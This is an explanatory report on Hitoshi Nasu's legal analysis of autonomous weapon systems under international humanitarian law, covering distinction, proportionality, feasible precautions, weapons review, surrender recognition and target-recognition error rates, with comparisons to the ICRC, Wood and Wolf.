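# Hitoshi Nasu on autonomous weapons and the law of targeting

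## Who is Hitoshi Nasu, and which rules of war are at issue?

Hitoshi Nasu is a professor of law at the United States Military Academy at West Point who writes on how the law of armed conflict applies to new military technology. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war fight. Since 2020 Nasu has written repeatedly about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Campaign groups and some governments want a new treaty to ban or restrict these weapons. Nasu opposes a ban and holds that existing law forbids the versions people have most reason to fear.

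Nasu had published the core of the position by June 2021 in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a post about a Turkish drone on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare. Nasu argues that commanders can use autonomous weapon systems lawfully if they limit beforehand where the weapons operate and what they operate against. No human then needs to exercise judgement at the moment the weapon engages a person. In Nasu's view, this creates no accountability gap, because commanders are always responsible for the means of warfare they employ.

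Nasu took a doctorate at the University of Sydney, taught law at the Australian National University from 2007 to 2017, and then became professor of international law at the University of Exeter in England. Nasu moved to West Point in September 2021 and, according to West Point, belongs to both its Lieber Institute and its Robotic Research Center. The institute's *Announcement* (2021) of the appointment said that a significant part of the job would be robotics and AI projects with the academy's engineers. Nasu had previously worked on the law on military nanotechnology and "invisibility technology". The announcement also includes Nasu's self-description as an "unorthodox legal realist and pragmatist".

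Nasu writes in a personal capacity. *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, an opinion piece for the Council on Foreign Relations with Colonel Christopher Korpela, then director of the robotics centre, carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' alone, and Nasu's recent posts carry a similar one. But a military academy pays Nasu's salary, and Nasu is open about having a stake in the outcome. Nasu told the dean in *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023), an episode of the academy's podcast, that the military needs public support, and the engineers who come with it, to "fight the next fight and win the next war". The dates suggest, however, that Nasu did not adopt the thesis to suit the academy, since the Kargu-2 post appeared three months before the move there, while Nasu was still at Exeter.

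### What Nasu has written on the subject

Five of the eight main pieces are short blog posts, and three of those each examine one particular weapon:

- August 2020: the University of Exeter (2020) announced Nasu's chapter on AI and the duty to respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, in a book edited by Eve Massingham and Annabel McConnachie.
- 10 June 2021: the Kargu-2 post.
- 1 July 2021: *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), on the legal review of another Turkish drone, for the Duke University blog Lawfire.
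- 23 September 2021: *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* (2021), on the stalled talks about lethal autonomous weapons systems.
- 31 March 2022: *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), on a drone swarm from the United Arab Emirates.
- Mid-2022, to judge by the events it mentions: the opinion piece with Korpela.
- 7 August 2023: the West Point podcast.
- 27 November 2023: *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023), on safeguards for military AI.

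The 2020 chapter is more worried in tone than anything after it. Opinio Juris' *What Lies Beneath* (2021), a discussion on an international law blog, welcomed it for looking past autonomous weapons to military AI in general. According to the University of Exeter's summary, Nasu examined the practical tools states have for keeping military AI within the law and found a gap between the duty and its implementation, which could grow if states use AI for hostile purposes. Export controls, for instance, usually serve national security and take little account of the law of armed conflict. The later posts maintain that the rules themselves are adequate. That view is compatible with the chapter's, but adequate rules do not close the gap in implementation that Nasu found.

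The November 2023 post appears to be Nasu's last on autonomous weapons in Articles of War. It is the only one listed under AI in the Lieber Institute's listing from August 2023 to October 2024, and the later entries, up to June 2025, concern neutrality, Taiwan, hybrid threats, electronic warfare and how battlefield conduct is judged. *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), a journal article, is about the gap between how soldiers apply the law during operations and how courts apply it afterwards. *Choice of Law in the Laws of War*, a June 2026 post, is about which body of rules governs a given military action, not about AI or autonomous weapons. The forthcoming work it mentions is on the seizure and destruction of property.

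### The rules on attacks

Most of the rules at issue are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, reviewed them one by one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The ICRC wants a new treaty, so it is not neutral, but it and Nasu disagree little about the wording of the existing rules. The rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so they cover a gun that returns fire as well as a bomber.

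The first rule is distinction, which allows an attacker to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 states the rule, and Articles 51 and 52 add detail. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank almost always meets both conditions, and a hotel can meet them while troops are lodging there. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective during the trip and becomes a civilian object again afterwards.

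People are harder to classify. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain but loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, even though the outward act is the same. When in doubt, an attacker must presume under the Protocol that the person is a civilian. Article 51(4) also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective. It would be indiscriminate to switch on a weapon that seeks out troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably set it off.

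Article 41 protects anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. States have no single agreed signal for surrender; the ICRC notes that the United States and Canada treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors, the old offence of giving no quarter. Nasu warned in a post on the UN talks that fielding an autonomous weapon without the means to recognise and spare people hors de combat would be contrary to that ban, and the ICRC cites the post in support.

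The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof would break the rule, although the sentry is a legitimate target. Compliance depends on expectations at the time of the decision, so an attacker who reasonably expected no civilian deaths does not break the rule merely because some occur. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Lawyers also disagree about whether to assess strikes together or separately. Several states, including the United Kingdom and France, insist on weighing the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this where strikes belong together, as when self-guided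 munitions hit several radars to open a gap in one air-defence system. Otherwise it wants each strike assessed separately.

Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and it is the most practical of these provisions. Take an army that wants to stop ammunition trucks from crossing a river by a certain bridge:

- It must do everything feasible to verify that the bridge is a military objective, for instance that the trucks still use it.
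- It must choose the weapon, the method and the hour so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
- It must give effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.
- It must cancel or suspend the attack, under Article 57(2)(b), if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive, say because a bus has driven onto the bridge.
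- If a second bridge offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, it must attack that one.

States have defined "feasible", in treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, as what is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian as well as military. A headquarters with a surveillance drone overhead and an afternoon to plan must therefore check more than a platoon under fire. The definition does not settle whether feasibility depends only on the weapon used or also on the other weapons available. In the Hunter 2-S post, Nasu writes that using a weapon without the ability to suspend or cancel an attack is not necessarily unlawful when suspending or cancelling it is not feasible. The ICRC also counts precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon, so a commander who had a recallable missile available might have to use it.

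Most of these rules also bind states that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States, which signed it but has not ratified it. Distinction, proportionality, precautions and the protection of people hors de combat are also part of customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. Nasu also relies on custom because the Protocol governs international armed conflicts, and the fighting in Libya that the Kargu-2 post discusses was apparently a civil war. That post relies on customary rules and cites no article of the Protocol.

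Geography also limits the treaty rules. Under Article 49(3), they cover attacks launched from anywhere against targets on land, but they cover operations at sea or in the air only to the extent that these may affect civilians on land. In the 2026 post, Nasu takes "affect" to mean physical harm, not economic loss. On that reading, a strike on a warship far from any coast falls under the separate law of naval warfare.

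### Weapons review

Long before any attack, Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Nasu points out in the Alpagu essay that no standard method exists and that the laws to check vary with the treaties a state has joined. Two prohibitions apply to every state, one on weapons that strike lawful targets and civilians indiscriminately and the other on weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

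Weapons law may allow a small drone that kills its target with near certainty by exploding close by, but it prohibits the same drone loaded with a chemical that disables people temporarily without killing them, because states have banned chemical weapons outright. Nasu calls this the "paradox" of weapons law.

The review of an autonomous system has to cover its behaviour as well as its warhead. The ICRC holds that a state must review a system again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets after approval. It is less certain how many states are obliged to conduct reviews at all. Nasu wrote that the duty fell on Turkey, the Alpagu's maker, but Turkey had not joined the Protocol. The ICRC lists customary counterparts for the rules on attacks but none for Article 36, though it calls reviews a critical tool for every state.

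### A weapon that attacks and software that advises

The ICRC describes an autonomous weapon system as one that strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user chooses the profile and switches the weapon on, but usually does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine meets it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the definition is broad enough to include anti-radiation missiles, many loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) and the close-in guns that most navies use against incoming missiles.

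This breadth helps Nasu. If navies have used autonomous weapons for years, the burden of proof shifts to those who call them unlawful. Nasu and Korpela argue that surface-to-air missiles and loitering munitions already work with no human in the loop once activated. But the ICRC observes that militaries typically use such systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. That record supports Nasu's point about confining the weapon, but it is a much weaker precedent for drones that hunt people.

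Some of Nasu's own examples are borderline or fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons. The definition does not cover autonomous navigation or locking on to a target that a human has already picked. It therefore excludes the Nova 2, a small drone that maps buildings and tunnels. It probably also excludes the Hunter 2-S if, as Nasu supposes, an operator selects the target and the swarm works out how to hit it.

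Decision-support software sifts images or other intelligence and proposes targets, but a person decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes such tools from its paper. Nasu also distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, writing in the Hunter 2-S post that AI can make intelligence analysis faster and more accurate while the ultimate decision rests with human commanders. Nasu discusses the benefits of such help in an episode of the Law and the Future of War podcast. The same image-recognition program could serve in either role. If it flags a vehicle on an analyst's screen, an officer must still do everything feasible to verify what the vehicle is. Nobody checks the match if the program runs aboard an armed drone with no operator, so the officer must have done that work before launch, for every vehicle the drone might meet.

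## Can a weapon that picks its own targets tell who may be attacked?

In the June 2021 Lieber Institute post on the Kargu-2, Nasu set out how an officer could do that work in advance. The Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, attacks by setting off an explosive charge close to its target. An operator can fly it by hand, but STM also advertises onboard machine-learning software that lets it select and attack targets, including people, by itself.

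Nasu was responding to news reports that a Kargu-2 might have been the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. The reports drew on a few lines by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) about an offensive that the Government of National Accord launched in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. According to the Panel, armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which the Panel called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

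The Panel did not report that any Kargu-2 attacked without a link, or that one killed anybody. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints a Verge article that took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's soldiers, but in the Panel's own text the phrase appears to refer to Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. Jack McDonald of King's College London noted in the same article that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. The best guess in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is that the drones could pick out moving objects in video and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not make decisions according to the law.

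Nasu thinks the search for a first victim is misguided from a humanitarian point of view. The important questions are whether the drone could operate within the law of armed conflict and whether the people who used it did so lawfully. In the post, Nasu does not judge the attacks in Libya, because the Panel did not report whether they were unlawful.

### What a camera can recognise

Image-recognition software learns from example pictures which visual features go with each category, so it works best when the members of a category look alike. Nasu accepts that software trained on uniforms and similar marks of membership would partly satisfy the rule of distinction. Nathan Wood, who researches military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, is more confident. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that distinction in a war between regular armies largely consists of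 recognising objects, and that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform.

In wars like the one in Libya, members of armed groups often wear civilian clothes, as do civilians who join the fighting for a while. Nasu considers adding sensors that detect weapons, but a farmer may carry a rifle to defend the land, and sensors set to detect every armed fighter will detect the farmer too. Nasu also notes that SKYNET, a US National Security Agency project that used machine learning to find targets from behaviour such as mobile phone use, did not produce the desired results.

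Another option is to have the software look for hostile conduct. In the July 2021 essay on the Alpagu, another STM drone, Nasu suggests programming the drone to engage only high-priority targets, such as people who are firing weapons. Wood similarly proposes that in irregular wars the weapon hold fire until an armed person aims at friendly troops or protected people. Such a weapon would not attack a lookout or someone phoning in mortar coordinates, although both may be lawful targets. It would also still mistake a farmer shooting at cattle thieves for a lawful target, although the farmer is not taking part in the war.

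### Keeping the weapon away from civilians

Nasu's main answer is to limit where the weapon is used. In the Kargu-2 post, Nasu writes that commanders can "almost entirely" avoid the problem by restricting the drone to a battlefield environment where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to eliminate the chance of any being present. If they are right that no civilians are there, the software cannot mistake one for a fighter, even without better recognition.

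Proportionality then stops being an issue as well, because if the expected civilian harm is zero, there is nothing to compare with the military advantage. This helps because the comparison is probably the hardest part of the law to automate. Backstrom and Henderson (2012), in *New technologies and warfare*, an issue of the International Review of the Red Cross, liken it to comparing apples and oranges and wonder where a programmer would start. They too recommend using such weapons in ways that reduce the risk of civilian harm.

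This argument is incomplete, because the proportionality rule also covers damage to civilian objects, such as the houses in an evacuated village. The area must therefore be free of civilian property as well as civilians, or the warhead must be too small to do much damage around the target. In the March 2022 Lieber Institute post on the Hunter 2-S, Nasu observes that high-explosive munitions endanger a wider area than drones that destroy a vehicle by direct impact.

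The Hunter 2-S avoids much of the recognition problem in another way. The Emirati company Halcon unveiled it in February 2022 as a swarm of drones, each 1.25 metres long, apparently for destroying military aircraft and armoured vehicles. Nasu supposes that an operator first chooses the target. The drones then recognise it, calculate how many of them are needed to destroy it, and dive. The software only has to find something that people have already judged to be a military objective. Appearance alone is often not enough to make that judgement. Nasu gives the example of a civilian vehicle carrying a bomb to a checkpoint.

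Nasu treats human mistakes in such an attack differently from software mistakes. Suppose analysts wrongly conclude that a lorry is carrying rockets, and the swarm destroys it. Nasu holds that leaving the final identification to the swarm does not in itself breach distinction, because the swarm correctly tracked the object that people had chosen. Now suppose the analysts chose a real rocket launcher but the software mistook a mobile crane for it. A commander would be launching an indiscriminate attack if they knew that the risk of such a mistake was "intolerable", or if they used the swarm in surroundings where it was known to make such mistakes. Nasu does not say how large a risk is intolerable.

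Wood would allow attacks that this test appears to forbid. Wood imagines an army that wants to destroy a command centre in a city where between five and ten civilians work. It can drop a bomb that will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The army expects the drone to kill three to five civilians by mistake. Wood assumes that proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths, and argues that the army may use the drone and would normally have to prefer it to the bomb. Wood's reason is that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons, and the person who launches the drone directs it at the command centre. On this view, the civilians killed by the drone are incidental casualties, as they would be if the army had used the bomb.

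Wood is surely right that the drone is the less deadly choice. But the bomb would kill the cleaners because they are near the target, while the drone would select them as targets, and its user knows that it makes this mistake. If known recognition errors count only as incidental harm, using even a very inaccurate weapon could be lawful when the objective is valuable enough, and the rule of distinction would add little to the rule of proportionality. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and has no aims of its own, so any breach must lie in its user's choice.

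### How much error does the law allow?

In the Alpagu essay, Nasu separates systematic errors from random ones. A systematic error comes from the weapon's design or its interaction with its surroundings. A drone trained on pictures from the desert, for instance, might regularly misidentify people in snow. Developers can correct such errors, and commanders can compensate by keeping the drone out of the snow. Random errors are harder to control, because the same drone in the same conditions is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

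The law has no agreed error rate for identifying targets. An international tribunal has asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe that an object was a military objective, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Backstrom and Henderson argue that software would need a number instead, such as 95% confidence. They would raise that threshold to allow for uncertainty in the sensors. If the sensors are uncertain by one percentage point, the match must reach 96%. At ten points, the threshold would exceed 100%, so no match could meet it and the weapon should not fire on its own.

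Nasu adopts this shift from a commander's belief to a measured probability, but does not say what margin of error is lawful. Nasu also warns that field testing alone does not produce good enough data to show that a weapon will be reliable in use. Backstrom and Henderson cite an American finding that target-recognition systems that worked in the laboratory were unreliable with real data.

Vestner (2025), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, argues more broadly that some of the indeterminate terms in the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions will become more objective as armed forces use AI for targeting. Nasu wants states to work out the technical standards together. If they do not, the law could still evolve as Vestner describes, but armed forces and their suppliers would in practice choose the numerical standards.

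A single number can also mislead. In an example invented for this report, a classifier correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. There are 100 fighters in the area, and the drones attack everyone the classifier flags.

| Civilians in the area | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
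| 1,000 | 95 | 20 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 95 | 200 | 68% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. If the law required 95% of targets to be correct, this classifier would pass with up to 250 civilians in the area and fail with more. Nasu makes the general point in a September 2021 Lieber Institute post that nobody can measure a weapon's reliability apart from its context. Confinement is powerful because it leaves fewer people for the software to misidentify, even if the software doesn't improve.

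Limiting the area helps less when it contains few fighters. With 10 fighters and 250 civilians, about a third of the targets would be civilians, so an area that is acceptable for fighting a battalion may be unacceptable for attacking a small group. If the drones examined each civilian ten times, and the errors were independent, they would wrongly flag about 18% of the civilians instead of 2%. A commander who limits the area but lets the drones circle for hours may therefore lose much of the benefit.

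In the same September 2021 post, Nasu objects to setting a stricter standard for autonomous weapons than for other weapons. Canada had argued for a "high degree" of reliability and predictability. Nasu calls this a double standard if the rules for older weapons stay the same, and cites Finland's concern that it could encourage armies to keep using less precise systems. Soldiers also decide on limited information, and modern forces often attack targets they cannot see.

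The objection is sound when the alternative to a drone is an artillery barrage, but weaker when it is a soldier who can check the target again. Soldiers make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program has the same systematic faults, so one fault can recur across a whole fleet before anyone notices. That is a reason to demand more evidence before an army fields the weapon, even if the permitted error rate is the same. Nasu also gives no error rate for soldiers, so it is difficult to say which standard is stricter.

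### Surrendering to a machine

Even a battlefield without civilians can contain people whom the law protects. Nasu notes that this may have mattered in Libya, where the drones were reportedly pursuing retreating troops. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but some may be wounded or trying to surrender. Suppose that 20 of the 100 fighters in the example are hors de combat and that the classifier cannot distinguish them from the rest. With no civilians present, it will flag 95 fighters, including 19 of those 20, so a fifth of its targets will be people whom the law forbids attacking.

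Some signs of surrender are easy for a machine to detect, and Nasu suggests that abandoning a weapon could be one, particularly if the drone finds its targets by detecting weapons. But an injured soldier may be unable to throw a rifle away, and a camera may not reveal that someone is unconscious or bleeding internally. Nasu thinks advanced biometric sensors might eventually allow automated medical screening.

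Machines are also easy to deceive. If a drone spares everyone who drops a rifle, soldiers can drop their rifles when it arrives and pick them up when it leaves. The law forbids perfidy, which includes feigning surrender to betray an enemy's trust, but only when it results in a person being killed or injured (or captured, for parties to Additional Protocol I). Tricking a drone generally doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. Nasu worries that this loophole could greatly reduce the military value of autonomous weapons.

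Nasu suggests that states develop a universally recognised surrender protocol that machines can recognise and act on. Nasu does not specify the signal, except to say that it would not be quite as simple as a white flag or a gesture. The protocol would also need a way to take surrendering soldiers out of action. That could be the harder part, because a drone cannot take prisoners. If it is operating far ahead of its own troops, there may be nobody to collect those who surrender.

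Wood sees less difficulty here. The Protocol protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess at intentions, and machines can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. An attacker's duty towards the wounded depends on what the attacker could reasonably know. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear the people there, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and the law does not require the same of both. Wood concludes that an autonomous weapon with poor sensors is not unlawful in general, but its limits restrict where commanders may use it.

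Nasu is stricter about users who know that a drone cannot spare the wounded or surrendering, since sending it out may breach the ban on denying quarter. Wood comes close to this in a footnote, accepting that a weapon certain to kill every enemy fighter would be unlawful. Autonomous weapons would therefore arguably need a minimal ability to recognise people hors de combat, or their users would have to avoid the problem, for instance by using them only in single strikes. A drone that destroys itself in its first attack cannot return to kill the survivors, but it can still target someone whom another weapon has already wounded.

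### Who establishes that no civilians are there?

Nasu and the ICRC disagree about a treaty, but they are closer on confining autonomous weapons to certain situations than that disagreement suggests. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC proposed limiting the weapons to situations such as those where no civilians or civilian objects are present. But it also wanted human supervision and a ban on autonomous attacks on people, which would rule out using the Kargu-2 against people even where no civilians are present. The ICRC also warned that armed forces were interested in using autonomous weapons over larger areas, for longer periods and in cities.

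Civilians are often absent from the sea, deserts and some fortified front lines, but seldom from cities. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that the spread of civil wars, including urban ones, was a significant barrier to machines distinguishing civilians from lawful targets. The Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked supply convoys, which normally use roads that civilians use too, and the Panel does not mention in its account of the offensive whether any civilians were nearby. An enemy who knows about the restriction can also escape the drones by moving into a town.

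Landmines offer a precedent for keeping a weapon and civilians apart. Nasu points to a treaty rule that anti-personnel mines must destroy or deactivate themselves unless the army that lays them marks, protects and monitors the area to keep civilians out. Backstrom and Henderson recall that armies laid many mines without adequate thought for civilians, or in deliberate disregard of them, and that most states eventually agreed to ban anti-personnel mines that people set off by stepping on them. So armies may not maintain the confinement that the law requires. Drones are in one respect harder to confine, since the edge of their operating area is marked on a map rather than by a fence that civilians could see.

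Nasu leaves checking for civilians to commanders, who need staff to do it. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms for limiting civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). This weakens the practical case for relying on confinement, though it does not refute Nasu's legal argument.

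Commanders must also decide what to do when the information is unclear. The US Defense Department had denied in its Law of War Manual that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. In July 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published in Articles of War, Nasu and his West Point colleague Sean Watts criticised the change. They point out that under Additional Protocol I a person is to be "considered" a civilian, and only in case of doubt. The drafters deliberately replaced the word "presumed", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand.

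Nasu and Watts read the rule as modest, meant to stop soldiers from shooting before they check the target. It does not apply when there is no reason for doubt, and states differ on how much doubt is enough. Britain requires "substantial doubt", while Norway weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. They consider it unsettled whether the presumption is customary law. Others disagree. Arthur van Coller's survey of the debate, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, cites Adil Haque's view that states now widely accept the doubt rule as custom, and Michael Schmitt's view that the revision matches both customary law and actual practice.

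Nasu and Watts do not discuss autonomous weapons in the post, but their reading fits the confinement argument well. If a commander has good reason to believe that an area is empty of civilians, an armed figure there raises no doubt, and the presumption does not apply. They also ask whether a commander could overcome the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. A commander using an autonomous drone would have to do something similar, settling the status of everyone in the area before launch.

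That makes the quality of the commander's information critical. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, writing in the same Articles of War series, note that much of it now comes from commercial satellites and automated analysis, and ask who can still meaningfully question these systems. If the data wrongly show that a village is empty, a soldier who walks into it may notice signs of civilians, such as washing on the lines, that a drone looking only for people with rifles will miss.

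## What precautions must be built in, and could they become binding law?

A drone launched on wrong or outdated information need not hurt anyone if it can break off its attack. Nasu discusses this possibility most fully in the March 2022 Lieber Institute post on the Hunter 2-S, an Emirati drone swarm that recognises a target its operator has apparently already chosen. Because the drones can circle before they dive, there may be time to stop them after launch, but it is less clear when the law obliges anyone to use that time.

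### One attack, step by step

Suppose analysts find a rocket launcher parked beside a farm track. On Nasu's account, the attack and the duties that go with it run roughly as follows:

1. People select the launcher. They must take feasible steps to verify that it is a military objective. If they expect civilians nearby, they must also monitor the area and decide beforehand what level of civilian casualties the launcher's destruction would justify.
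2. The commander picks the swarm, and the drones work out how many of them should dive. Staff officers normally make such calculations before launch, a process called weaponeering.
3. The drones compare their camera images with the chosen target. Nasu treats this as part of the duty to verify, so before engaging, the system "must" characterise the object accurately and confirm that it is a lawful target.
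4. Something is wrong. The image does not match, the launcher no longer counts as a military objective, or a family is walking up the track. Nasu poses what the drones should do in each case as a question of feasibility.
5. The drones abandon the dive and return to circling. Nasu writes that armed forces may need to consider this option if the technology for it is viable.

The last step is a version of "shift cold", in which an operator diverts a munition already in flight to a point where it will do little or no harm. A laser-guided bomb still has to land somewhere, whereas a drone can go back to circling. Nasu points out that a circling drone is unlikely to hurt anyone, but that it will eventually run out of power and come down with its warhead, so a safe abort also requires a way to disarm it.

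Nasu's answer on mismatches seems too cautious. A duty to check the image should normally come with a duty to stop, because checking is of little use if the drone dives whatever the result. A mismatch is also the easiest problem to program for, because the software has already made the comparison. To notice the family, the drones must search the surroundings as well as the target. A change in legal status may not be visible. For example, a lorry that an army has just returned to its civilian owner looks the same as it did an hour earlier.

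Even so, Nasu is right that a weapon is not unlawful merely because it cannot abort. Artillery is lawful although gunners cannot recall a shell and must take their precautions before they fire. However, Nasu's reliance on feasibility fits customary law better than the treaty. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if a problem "becomes apparent", and does not mention feasibility, whereas the ICRC's study of customary law describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend. Neither makes clear to whom the problem must become apparent, so it is unclear whether the duty applies when a drone out of radio contact registers a mismatch and no human knows about it.

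### Does a new option raise the standard?

Which precautions are feasible depends partly on a force's equipment. A force whose drones can return to circling cannot claim that aborting an attack is impossible, so a new technical option raises the standard for forces that have it. It is harder to say whether a force must buy that option.

Renato Wolf, a legal scholar in Australia, argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. If an abort function needs an expensive extra sensor on every drone, an army may reasonably decline it. It would be much harder to justify declining a software update that did the same job. The update would still bring some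 disadvantage, because a circling drone gives air defences another chance to shoot it down.

Nasu does not go as far as saying that armies must acquire the function. The Hunter 2-S post says that the ethical case for the swarm would be even stronger if the swarm could correct human mistakes, such as wrong coordinates, by suspending the attack. In their Council on Foreign Relations piece, Nasu and Korpela cite the same capability as an argument against a ban, since drones could suspend an attack when their sensors detect civilians or a mismatch. But an army that buys a cheaper version without the function does not provide this benefit, and it may have fewer duties during the attack than an army with the better version. In the ICRC's view, feasible precautions include those possible with other available weapons. This reduces the perverse incentive to buy the cheaper version, but only for an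 army that has both.

### When software proposes the target

The drones' image check can show that they have found the object the analysts chose, but not that the analysts chose correctly. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers both. During the Kosovo war, NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building, although no one thought an embassy was a lawful target. If the law required care only in deciding what counts as a target, an army could identify its targets carelessly without breaking the law.

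Wolf discusses decision-support software, which the operator of a Hunter 2-S might well use in the first step of the attack. Wolf's main example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to rate residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The facts are disputed, and Wolf uses the report only as an illustration. Software of this kind usually cannot observe membership of an armed group, so it relies on signs such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Those signs make it more likely that a person is a lawful target, but they do not make the person one.

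Wolf argues that the first precaution is to measure what share of the people flagged by the software are civilians. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether the benefit of a further precaution outweighs its drawbacks. Halving the error rate saves far more civilians if 20% of those flagged are civilians than if 1% are. If the rate is extremely high and the human operator does not correct the errors, the attacks may be indiscriminate.

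The army must then decide how strong the evidence has to be. Wolf imagines a system in which 99% of the people who show every sign are militants, but only half of all militants show every sign. If the army accepts a weaker match, it will find more militants but also flag more civilians. Wolf thinks commanders must quantify both effects before they can judge whether a stricter threshold is feasible.

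Human approval helps only to the extent that it catches errors. Operators using Lavender reportedly checked only that the person was male. Suppose software flags 100 people, including 20 civilians, four of whom are women. The check removes the four women and leaves 16 civilians among 96 targets, or about 17%. An operator could catch more errors with information the software has not used, or with enough time and data to judge whether the proposal looks right. But people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too much, particularly when tired or rushed.

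Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more errors than people, and if it makes fewer, the duty to verify may favour using it. But Wolf's argument makes it harder to separate, as Nasu does, human mistakes in choosing a target from software mistakes in recognising it. If an officer takes a few seconds to approve a target that software has proposed, a mistake is partly of each kind. Nasu relies on commanders to make the final decision, but Wolf's analysis suggests also asking how many bad proposals they actually reject.

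### Safeguards for a weapon that goes wrong

A weapon's performance can also deteriorate after launch, for instance if an enemy interferes with its sensors. In the September 2021 Lieber Institute post on the UN talks, Nasu suggested that states might agree on a duty to build in safeguards. The weapon would destroy itself, disarm its trigger or divert to a safe area if its target turned out to be protected, or if civilians unexpectedly appeared and the likely harm rose above a preset limit.

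Nasu draws on rules for older weapons that also act without their users:

- Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons puts figures on the self-destruct rule for anti-personnel landmines. No more than one mine in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.
- Automatic contact mines at sea must become harmless once the side that laid them loses control of them. The 1907 Hague Convention allows up to an hour for mines that are not anchored.
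- Torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their mark.

It is unclear which of these rules fits a new weapon at sea. The University of Exeter's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu on lethal autonomous maritime systems* summarises an article by Nasu and David Letts of the Australian National University about unmanned craft that can navigate by themselves and blow themselves up. States have not agreed whether such a craft is a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine. The classification affects its navigational rights in peacetime and what it may do in war, and Nasu and Letts say policymakers should treat the question as an urgent priority. It could also affect which safeguard applies. A craft that turns round for a second attempt has not clearly missed in the way a torpedo can, and one designed to work without a radio link would fail the test for mines during normal operation.

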